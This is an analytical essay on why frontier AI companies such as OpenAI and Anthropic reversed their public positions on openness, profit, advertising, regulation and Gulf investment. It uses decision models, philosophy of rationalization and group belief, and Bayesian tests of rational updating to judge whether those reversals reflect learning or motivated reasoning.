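# Belief change and rationalization in the reversals of AI companies

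## AI companies that reversed themselves, and the question their reversals raise

Within about a decade, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have changed their public positions on whether to publish their research, make a profit and carry advertising, how far governments should regulate them, and how fast the technology should advance. Most of the examples come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Introducing OpenAI*, its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015), described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish". By June 2026, OpenAI was a business worth $852 billion, had long since stopped explaining how it built its leading models, and had filed paperwork to sell shares to the public.

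A company reverses itself when it adopts a position or practice it had publicly rejected, or abandons one it had publicly adopted. Leaders of AI companies have often explained reversals by saying that they changed their minds. Outsiders have trouble judging that explanation, largely because most of the reversals came while the companies needed much more money than before.

### Frontier labs and the cost of training

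A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, especially computing power ("compute"), covers five of these labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The margins of error are wide because most labs disclose little. OpenAI has published its electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

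Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts its training data well. For a frontier model, this takes so much arithmetic that thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months. Developers have found that larger models, trained on more data with more compute, generally perform better. The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling up in this way is the main route to more capable AI, so a lab that accepts it has to keep buying more compute.

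Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A dollar buys only about 49% more chip performance each year, so training costs should grow about 3.4 times a year (5 divided by 1.49), close to the 3.5 times that Epoch AI reports. At 3.5 times a year, if a frontier training run costs $100 million, its counterpart three years later costs more than $4 billion.

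Even that understates the expense, because the run that produces a released model is the last step of a longer search. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, showed a similar pattern when they disclosed their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A rival that learns which experiments worked could in principle skip many of them and copy the result for a fraction of the price. Denain and Wu found the evidence that followers save money this way inconclusive, but the possibility gives a lab a commercial reason for secrecy.

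Staff are also expensive. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67% of development cost to hardware, and researchers' pay was part of the rest. Labs must also run the finished models for users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

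### How the labs raise the money

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips and earn their money from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and have to pay for it with money from investors and customers.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute profits, so it cannot offer investors a return. In 2015 this did not seem like a serious handicap, because Musk, Sam Altman, Amazon's cloud business and others had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

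Four years later, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars. In *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), it announced a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid it had designed. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

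The third form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests and has no cap on returns. Anthropic and xAI had already taken this form when OpenAI (2025) said in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that its for-profit arm would do the same and drop its caps. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that serving all of humanity currently required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. OpenAI completed the change that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

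The people who decide a lab's policy may also own part of the lab. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, revealed in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The next source of capital is the stock market. Anthropic disclosed on June 1, 2026 that it was moving toward a public offering of shares, and OpenAI announced a confidential filing a week later. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) noted that both companies had been losing more money than they made. They can cover such losses by selling shares or by earning more from users, including through advertising.

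### The main reversals

Some of the changes in the table below are too complicated to show in a single line. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued it for abandoning the nonprofit. OpenAI answered that its new structure broke no promise because nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late.

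OpenAI reversed itself twice on adult content. In August 2025, Altman said he was proud that ChatGPT had no sexual avatar. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts this remark with the change of policy two months later. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) gives Altman's reasons for the change. The plan to allow erotica then stalled (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026), and it still had no launch date in September 2026 (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

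OpenAI has moved part of the way back toward openness. The title of AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) quotes Altman's own verdict on the company's secrecy. On advertising, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) gives the later position. Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI* gives the earlier one, noting that Altman used to say he hated ads.

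| Subject | Earlier position | Later position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | 2015: OpenAI encourages its researchers to publish papers and code | 2023: OpenAI withholds the details of GPT-4; 2025: Altman calls for a more open strategy | 2023: competition and safety |
| Nonprofit structure | 2015: OpenAI is a nonprofit that aims to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders | 2019: capped-profit company; 2025: public benefit corporation without caps, under the nonprofit's control | The cost of compute |
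| Advertising | 2024: Altman calls advertising a "last resort" | January 2026: OpenAI announces tests of ads for users of its free and cheapest plans | Wider access for people who pay little or nothing |
| Adult content | August 2025: Altman is proud that ChatGPT has no sexual avatar | October 2025: Altman promises erotica for verified adults; March 2026: OpenAI shelves the plan | October: better protection of mental health, and treating adults like adults; March: a need for long-term research |
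| Government licensing | May 2023: Altman asks the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models | May 2025: Altman tells the Senate that a requirement of government approval before release would be disastrous | America's lead in AI |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | September 2023: Anthropic undertakes to pause training if its safety measures fall behind its models | February 2026: Anthropic gives up the commitment to pause on its own | One lab's pause would do little good while competitors carried on |
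| Pace of development | March 2023: Musk signs an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | 2023: Musk launches xAI to build such models | A pause was not realistic |

### What "we were wrong" can mean

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reporter asked Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, why the company had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." Vincent reports the exchange in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*.

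A leader who says this may be reporting new evidence, or a belief that the company's interest has shaped, perhaps without anyone noticing. The leader may also not believe the stated reason at all. The leader is insincere only in the last case, but the words are the same in all three.

These cases are harder to tell apart when evidence and commercial need arrive together, as they often do. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes some of the company's internal emails from 2017. In June of that year, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that the smallest cluster of machines with which a lab could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later, he wrote that OpenAI's plans would "ultimately require large amounts of capital". The discovery concerned both how AI research makes progress and how much OpenAI would have to pay, so it gave anyone who believed it both a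 scientific and a financial reason to leave the nonprofit form.

The GPT-4 technical report withheld details because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told Vincent that competition mattered more at the time and that safety would become more important later. OpenAI's retreat from adult content had at least three possible causes. The Next Web reported that engineers could not reliably filter out illegal material, advisers feared for users' mental health, and investors saw a "relatively small upside". Any one of these might have been enough, so we can't tell which was decisive without knowing what OpenAI would have done in the absence of the others.

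Knowing that a company profited from a change of mind does little to show whether the change was well founded, because a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars a year will have a commercial motive for many decisions, including good ones. Explaining a reversal by self-interest requires evidence beyond the motive itself, just as explaining it by new facts requires evidence that those facts changed the company's mind.

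That evidence is scarce because outsiders mostly see public statements such as blog posts, interviews and testimony. Private records tend to become public when the people involved fall out. OpenAI published the 2017 emails during its dispute with Musk. It chose which ones to include, blacked out passages and arranged the rest under headings that supported its side. The emails are still valuable because people wrote them before there was a lawsuit, but readers cannot tell what the unpublished ones contain. Outsiders also have to partly guess how strong the commercial pressure was. O'Brien observed that, as late as June 2026, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making or when it planned to turn a profit.

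### The positions that labs kept

The table also lists only reversals, so it cannot show how often a company gives up a position under financial pressure. Suppose that a lab took ten public positions, that all ten later came to conflict with its financial interests, and that it gave up three. Someone who studied only those three might conclude that the lab's principles never survive such a conflict, even though it kept the other seven. Estimating how often a company yields would also require a count of the positions it kept under the same pressure.

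Such a count is hard to make because a promise that a company keeps produces no event to report, whereas a reversal has a date, an announcement and usually some angry commentary. The wiki *Timeline of OpenAI* warns of a related bias toward including events that are well documented or have clear dates.

The positions that labs kept need the same scrutiny as the ones they dropped. In 2017 OpenAI refused Musk's demand for majority ownership and full control of the planned for-profit, and within months Musk, one of its main funders, had left. By OpenAI's account, it refused because one person's control would have been contrary to the mission. The refusal did put its funding at risk, but it also left the other founders in charge. In 2025 OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would stay in control of the business after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the regulators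 may have influenced the decision as much as conviction did. Other promises have never required a company to give anything up, so keeping them doesn't show what it would do under pressure.

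## What can change when a company changes its position

A lab that does what it once refused to do may have learned something. Its priorities or its circumstances may have changed. It may have talked itself into a convenient belief, or it may be hiding its real reason. These five explanations differ in what the lab knew, wanted and believed.

### A model of the decision

Suppose a lab launches a product only if the expected benefit, R, exceeds the expected harm, pL, where p is the probability of harm and L is its severity. L includes harm to other people, weighted by how much the lab cares about them. If R = 2, p = 0.5 and L = 6, the expected harm is 3, so the lab refuses to launch.

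Any of three changes would reverse that decision. If p falls to 0.3, the expected harm drops to 1.8, which is less than the benefit of 2. If R rises to 4, the benefit exceeds the expected harm of 3. If the lab lowers L to 3, the expected harm drops to 1.5. The fall in p is a change of belief about the facts, and the rise in R is not. The fall in L is a change of factual belief if the lab learned that injuries would be milder, but not if it now gives the same harm less weight.

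A lab updates a belief when it changes that belief in response to evidence, by about as much as the evidence warrants. When its values or priorities change, it sees the facts as it did before but cares more or less about some outcome. When only its circumstances change, perhaps because a rival has entered the market, it keeps both its estimate of the risk and its priorities. Such a lab would have launched earlier if the benefit had been 4 at that time.

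In the other two explanations, what the lab believes or says doesn't match its evidence or motives. A lab with a sincere but motivated belief thinks that p is 0.3 because it wants to launch, although its evidence still supports 0.5. A lab that offers a pretext launches because R has risen to 4 and tells the public that the risk has fallen, although it privately still thinks that p is 0.5.

| Explanation | R | p the lab believes | p the evidence supports | L | Reason the lab gives |
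|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the lab refuses) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | The risk is too high |
| Updated belief | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 | The risk is lower than we thought |
| Changed values | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | We now give this harm less weight |
| Changed circumstances | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | The benefit has grown |
| Motivated belief | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 | The risk is lower than we thought |
| Pretext | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | The risk is lower than we thought |

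The lab launches in all five rows and gives the same reason in three of them. An outsider who sees only the launch and the announcement cannot tell those three apart, because they don't know what the evidence supported or what the lab privately believed.

It can be hard to tell updating from changed circumstances, because either can lower p. If engineers build a filter that cuts the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.3, the lab is right to lower its estimate, but the old estimate was also right when the lab made it. The lab could then truthfully say "we have fixed the problem" but not "we were wrong." In October 2025, Altman said ChatGPT could allow erotica because OpenAI had better ways to protect users' mental health. He was claiming to have fixed a problem, so checking his claim means looking at the safeguards. Checking an admission of error would instead mean looking at what the company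 knew when it took its original position.

### How the explanations mix

Real decisions will often involve several of these changes at once. Suppose that good evidence lowers p to 0.4 while R rises to 2.5. The expected harm is now 2.4, which is less than the benefit, so the lab launches. It would have refused with the new evidence alone, because 2.4 is more than the old benefit of 2, or with the extra benefit alone, because 2.5 is less than the old expected harm of 3. The evidence and the money are therefore both operative reasons for the launch. A leader who mentions only the evidence is telling the truth but leaving out the other reason.

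If instead p falls to 0.3 and R rises to 4, either change alone would have been enough for the lab to launch. It would still launch without the money or without the evidence, so neither passes the test for an operative reason when we remove them one at a time, although together they plainly explain the launch. Engineers, advisers and investors each had their own grounds for OpenAI's retreat from adult content, so it may have been a case of this kind.

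Evidence and wishful thinking can also both affect a single estimate. With R at 2 and L at 6, the lab launches once p drops below one third. Suppose the evidence supports 0.4 but the lab, eager to launch, settles on 0.32. More than half of the fall from 0.5 was warranted, and the lab's leaders could honestly point to the studies that persuaded them. But the lab would not have launched without the unwarranted part of the fall. A small bias can change the decision only when the unbiased estimate is close to the threshold.

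### Sincerity, truth and justification

We can ask whether a lab believed its stated reason, whether that belief was true, and whether the evidence justified it. The English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford showed in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) how the answers to these questions can differ.

Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner doubts whether it is seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, puts aside his suspicions about the builders, and watches with a light heart as it leaves. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford accepted that the owner was sincere but held that "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2017).

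Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrived safely. In that version the owner's belief was true, but he had no better grounds for it, and Clifford thought him just as guilty. A belief can also be sincere and justified but false, as when an owner pays for a thorough inspection and then loses the ship to a flaw that no inspector could have found.

By the same reasoning, if a lab releases a model against its own earlier warnings and no disaster follows, that does not show the lab was justified in expecting none. A bad outcome does not prove carelessness either. To judge whether the lab was justified, an outsider needs to know what evidence it had at the time and how it examined that evidence. We learn more about the shipowner from his choice not to order an available inspection than from the fate of his ship.

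### What philosophers mean by rationalization

The way the shipowner came to his belief is a standard example of rationalization, which means producing reasons for a conclusion settled on other grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, gave a more precise account. A person favors a conclusion because of something that is not good evidence for it, such as self-interest. That factor then biases their search for justifications, and they end up endorsing one that leaves the factor out.

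In the main example, a newspaper seller accidentally gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana justifies keeping the money by telling herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her wet papers the week before anyway. If she had seen somebody else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis offered two tests for rationalization. The results suggest that Dana was rationalizing if she would have been about as confident without her justifications, either finding others or giving up on justifying herself, and if she would not have found those justifications good enough had she not wanted the money. Neither result proves it, because even a strongly motivated person sometimes gives up a conclusion when they can't find a plausible argument, and a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds a good one.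 The tests are also hard to apply to a company because they concern decisions it never had to make.

On this account, a deliberate lie is not a rationalization, because the person must accept the reasons at least weakly and for the moment. Many people use the word more broadly, to cover pretexts too. Under either usage, the quality of an argument doesn't determine whether it is a rationalization. Schwitzgebel (2007) pointed out in *What is "Rationalization"?* that someone can rationalize with a sound justification. A lab's new policy may therefore be good even if the lab rationalized it, and a good argument for the policy may not be the reason the lab adopted it.

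A person can also start with a biased opinion, investigate, and happen to find fully adequate grounds for it, which then become the real basis of the belief. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this "basis shifting". A lab might drop a commitment for financial reasons and only later find good evidence that it was useless. Its leaders could then truthfully say that they have good reasons for the present policy, but not that those reasons caused the change.

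### Why rationalization does harm, and a defense of it

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that moral questions are especially open to rationalization. People care about the answers, there is rarely a decisive proof, and an argument depends on many small judgments about what is plausible or relevant. Slight biases in these judgments can add up to a conclusion the person would not have reached otherwise. Deciding whether to release a powerful model involves many such judgments, about how likely misuse is, how far to trust a safety test, and what rivals will do.

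The damage they describe starts with overconfidence, which matters most when someone is about to do something risky. Rationalization also makes criticism less useful. In an honest exchange, refuting someone's stated reason removes some of the support for their belief, but a rationalizer just looks for another reason, because the real one was never stated. Self-criticism fails in the same way. Distrust then grows on both sides, since people notice rationalization more readily in others than in themselves.

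In the model, if a lab launched because R rose to 4, a regulator who proves that p is still 0.5 will change the lab's public explanation but not its decision. Shifting reasons are therefore a warning sign, but a weak one by themselves, because someone with several good reasons will also turn to the second when the first is refuted. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that being quick to conclude that other people are rationalizing can also be a rationalization, since it is a convenient way to dismiss their views.

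They also consider whether any of this matters if the arguments themselves get a fair hearing. A community may benefit from stubborn advocates, and weak arguments may be rejected whoever makes them. They reply that the quality of moral arguments is hard to assess, and that biases may not cancel out if most people lean the same way. This reply has some force for frontier labs, which share an interest in selling their models. A debate mainly among them would not balance that bias the way a debate among people with opposed interests might.

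In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) defends a form of rationalization in which a person who has already acted makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, then adopts them. This can improve later decisions rather than compound errors, because instincts, habits and social norms also guide action, and they often contain useful information that the person has never put into words. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, much of which is toxic. A woman who follows the custom and then concludes that the seafood must be dangerous has invented a reason for her behavior, but the reason is true and will help her make other decisions. Cushman calls such a reason a "useful fiction".

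In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel objected that people often rationalize before they act, and sometimes could not bring themselves to act without doing so. Dana makes her excuses first and keeps the money because of them. Cushman's explanation does not obviously extend to these rationalizations, which are the ones that license selfish or harmful behavior.

Another commentary disputed Cushman's evidence. In one of the examples, experimenters tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and the people then liked that destination more, but only by an average of 0.08 points on a six-point scale. The commentators added that interviews with the Fijian women showed that most already believed the forbidden foods were risky. They concluded that rationalization is rare and reasoning is widespread, but they expected more rationalization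 in ambiguous situations where people struggle to choose between comparable options. A close decision about releasing a model is such a situation, so their conclusion is less reassuring for labs than for people in everyday life.

Even if Cushman is right about individuals, his defense of rationalization applies poorly to companies. It depends on instincts and customs having developed under pressures that favored what was good for the people who followed them, whereas markets favor business practices that make money. A lab that reasoned backward from a profitable product to what must be true of it might learn something about R, but very little about the harm to people outside the company.

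### What it means for a company to believe something

Unlike the shipowner, who is one person, a lab has a board, executives, researchers and communications staff, who may disagree. When Sutskever said "we were wrong" about openness, it was unclear how many people at OpenAI had held the old view, or how many had given it up.

The simplest account is that a company believes what most of its members, or most of those who make its decisions, believe. Suppose six of a lab's ten leaders think a product is too dangerous, and the lab replaces three of the six with people who disagree. Seven of the ten now disagree, so on this account the company has changed its mind, even though nobody in it has changed theirs or considered any new evidence.

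The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues in *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body, even if they have doubts individually. A committee can adopt a compromise that none of its members would have written, and if a member then contradicts it while speaking for the committee, the others have grounds for complaint. This account describes official positions well. A lab's published policy commits its staff in roughly this way, and the lab can change the policy by a decision at a particular time.

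Jennifer Lackey objected in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that accounts of this kind make it too easy for a company to believe what suits it. In her example, the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is dangerous but, because of the money at stake, agree that the company's official position will be that it is safe. If joint agreement were enough for belief, the company would believe that smoking is safe and could not be lying when it said so. On Lackey's own account, a group believes something only if a significant share of its members with decision-making power believe it and their grounds for believing it cohere. She holds that a group lies when it asserts something it believes to be false and intends to deceive.

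Lackey's account explains how a company can offer a pretext through an honest spokesperson. The company is insincere if its executives invented the reason, even if the spokesperson repeats it in good faith.

We could also look at the premises a company acts on. If a lab claims that a risk is negligible but buys insurance against it and keeps its own staff away from the product, it is acting as if the risk were worth guarding against. Outsiders can sometimes observe such conduct, which makes this approach practical, but a company can act on a premise without believing it, just as a careful engineer designs a bridge for a storm she does not expect. The premises a board accepts may also lead to a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose one of three directors thinks a product is both safe and profitable, another thinks it is only safe, and the third thinks it is only profitable. A board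 that votes on each premise separately will find a majority for both and launch, even though two of the three directors oppose launching.

Anyone explaining why a lab changed its position should name the people whose beliefs they are describing, where the record allows. An executive's private message is good evidence of that executive's reasons but weaker evidence of the board's.

### Anthropic's memo on Gulf investment

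In July 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Wired* obtained the message, and other outlets quoted it from *Wired*'s report, so they do not independently confirm the wording. Anthropic did not dispute the wording in its reply to the press.

The year before, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Amodei had also written in a 2024 essay that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The size of the reversal depends on how broadly one reads those statements. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic first ruled out all money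 from the region and then backtracked. But the refusal on record concerned Saudi Arabia, and a UAE investment firm bought into Anthropic through the same FTX sale, as Kurko (2025) noted in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*.

Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators", and did not argue that the harm had become less likely. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". By his account, refusing the money had become more damaging to Anthropic. He put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, and wrote that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Kurko also quotes him describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by deepening their ties to the region. Amodei regretted that Anthropic had to deal with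 this alone, since the industry had no common position.

In the model, this is a claim that circumstances had changed, with R rising while p and L stayed roughly the same. Public events give it some support. OpenAI had Emirati backing for its data center project, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had accompanied President Trump to the Gulf that May without anyone from Anthropic. Amodei's priorities may also have changed. If he had once treated refusing such money as an absolute rule, no increase in R should have moved him, so he must have turned the rule into one consideration among others. If he had always weighed costs and benefits, his values may not have changed. His statements from 2024 do not show which is true.

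The memo does not fit Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition of rationalization well, because Amodei openly named the self-interested factor. Some of his supporting judgments could still have been motivated. He proposed to accept only "purely financial" investment that would give the investors no leverage, and a company that needs money would like to believe this is possible. But he admitted that the hope of future funding would give investors "some soft power", and worried that the largest sums might come with further demands. Someone protecting a comfortable belief would probably have left out those concerns. He was less open to outside criticism. According to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), he treated the likely charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who understood the issues poorly.

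Pretext is a less natural reading, since people who invent reasons usually invent more flattering ones. But Amodei did have to persuade employees of a company that presents itself as putting safety first. "Staying on the frontier" could mean protecting the company's revenue or keeping a safety-minded lab in a position of influence, and both would count toward R. The memo shows that Amodei gave commercial need as the reason, but not how far he valued commercial success for its own sake.

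Anthropic's public reply was quite different from the memo. A spokesperson told Benzinga, for *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It*, that the company believed in "sharing the benefits of AI" and served the Middle East commercially, as it did other regions. That may well be true, but it concerns selling to the region rather than accepting investment from it. The reply did not mention that Anthropic needed the capital.

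Soon afterwards, in September 2025, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, joined two larger rounds in February and May 2026. That May, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's part-ownership suggested a "cynical policy position" rather than a sincere passion for democracy. Anthropic declined to comment.

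Tokson's inference is too quick. A person can sincerely want democracies to lead and still accept a small Emirati shareholding to stay competitive, which is close to what Amodei had told his staff. The Intercept itself thought that the stake was probably small and its influence limited. The investments do show that Anthropic was willing to compromise its opposition to authoritarian power in exchange for capital, and Amodei's prediction about who would benefit proved correct. After Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) put MGX's gain at $20 billion.

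## What rational updating predicts, and how motivated reasoning can imitate it

A lab that has learned something and a lab that believes what it wants to believe can reach the same estimate of a risk and explain it in the same words. To tell them apart, we need a standard for how far evidence should move a belief, and probability theory provides one. It also limits how a rational person's beliefs can change over time, even if an outsider doesn't know what evidence that person saw.

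### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or 3/7. To update on a piece of evidence, a person multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is safe to release. It runs a test that safe models pass two-thirds of the time and unsafe models pass 4 times in 21, or about 19%. A pass is 3.5 times as likely if the model is safe, so it raises the odds of safety from 3/7 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. A failure is about 0.41 times as likely if the model is safe, so it lowers the probability to 15%.

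The lab should end up at 60% after a pass, whatever result it hoped for. If a result is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the lab's belief should not change.

People often break this rule without any motive. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A lab that overreacts to a weak study may therefore just be making a common mistake.

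### The constraint on expected beliefs

Imagine 300 models like the one above, of which 90 (30%) are safe. On the test, 60 of the safe models and 40 of the unsafe ones pass, so 60% of the models that pass are safe. Of the 200 that fail, 30 are safe, which is 15%. The test doesn't make any model safer, so the two groups together still contain 90 safe models.

Before it runs the test, then, the lab has a one-third chance of moving to 60% and a two-thirds chance of moving to 15%. The average is the belief it already holds:

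1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 15% = 30%

Whatever the evidence, a rational person's expected future belief equals their present belief, because someone who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have a reason to be more confident today. Only the average change has to be zero, so one direction can be more likely than the other. In this example, the lab is twice as likely to become less confident as more confident, but the rise would be twice as large as the fall.

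Suppose an outsider can predict, just from a lab's financial interests, that its beliefs will on average move in the profitable direction. That is suspicious, because the lab knows its own interests too and should already have allowed for anything they imply about the facts. The prediction would be less suspicious if the outsider had seen test results that the lab had not.

A run of convenient changes can be strong evidence of bias. Suppose a lab changes its mind on six unrelated questions, and an unbiased lab would have been equally likely to move either way on each. The chance that all six changes would favor an unbiased lab's business is 1 in 64. If the lab were biased enough to move in the profitable direction 90% of the time, the chance would be 53%, about 34 times higher.

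Most of the reversals by AI companies brought in money or removed a restraint, but we can't simply apply this calculation to them. Several shared a cause, the rising cost of compute, and they attracted attention because they were reversals. They were also changes of policy, and the constraint applies only to beliefs. A growing need for money can predictably change a lab's policy without changing its beliefs.

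A single change of belief is weak evidence about whether someone is updating rationally. Someone who thinks a claim is 30% likely can rationally move to 60% or higher up to half the time. If this happened more often, their average later belief would exceed 30% even if it fell to zero in every other case. A move from 5% to certainty would be stronger evidence, since it should happen at most one time in 20, but outsiders rarely know what probability a lab started from.

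Large moves in one direction can also be rational. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If there are three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe in each, his chance of winning is 12.5%. It doubles with every week he gets through without a gaffe, to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Someone who watches him win will have become steadily more confident and been rational throughout, because each week an equally likely fall to zero balanced the possible rise.

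A lab watching for accidents is in a similar position. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a model it has released is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in any given month. After one month without an incident, it should lower its estimate to 47%, and after a year without one, to 22%. The chance of a year without an incident is 64%, so nearly two-thirds of labs in this position would rationally become less and less worried, which would also suit their commercial interests.

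### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin turned the constraint into a statistical test, and the final version of their paper appeared in 2021. The test compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much the person's uncertainty falls. To measure movement, they square each change in belief and add up the squares. They measure uncertainty as the belief multiplied by one minus the belief, which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, as it does for the safety test:

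| Result | Probability | New belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1/3 | 60% | 0.0900 | −0.0300 |
| Failure | 2/3 | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.0825 |
| Average | | 30% | 0.0450 | 0.0450 |

The equality follows from the constraint. If b is the old belief and c is the new one, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2b − 1)(b − c). The person already knows b, and c equals b on average, so this expression averages zero.

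Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise. When a belief starts at 50% and the truth eventually comes out, its total movement (the sum of its squared changes) should average 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that.

Researchers can run the test without knowing what evidence people saw, but they need the same people to report probabilities repeatedly on the same yes-or-no questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3 across the data. For beliefs that start at 50% and end in certainty, that takes about a dozen questions.

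They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had made almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted. Prices in a large sports betting market came much closer to the rational standard. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that movement was more than five times the fall in uncertainty in a survey of what people expected to earn. People also updated more when a job offer was better than they had expected, the kind of asymmetry wishful thinking would produce.

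Labs seldom supply data of this kind. They announce policies, which are yes-or-no decisions, and tend to explain their reasoning only when a policy changes. The question also changes from one announcement to the next, because the risk of releasing one model differs from the risk of releasing its successor. Different executives may make the statements, and any of them may choose a number for its effect on the audience.

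Even with good data, the test is poorly suited to catching a lab that drifts toward a convenient conclusion. It detects beliefs that tend to move back toward 50% or too far away from it, but it cannot detect errors in a step that starts at exactly 50%. Someone who moved from 50% to 75% on every question would pass the test despite violating the constraint.

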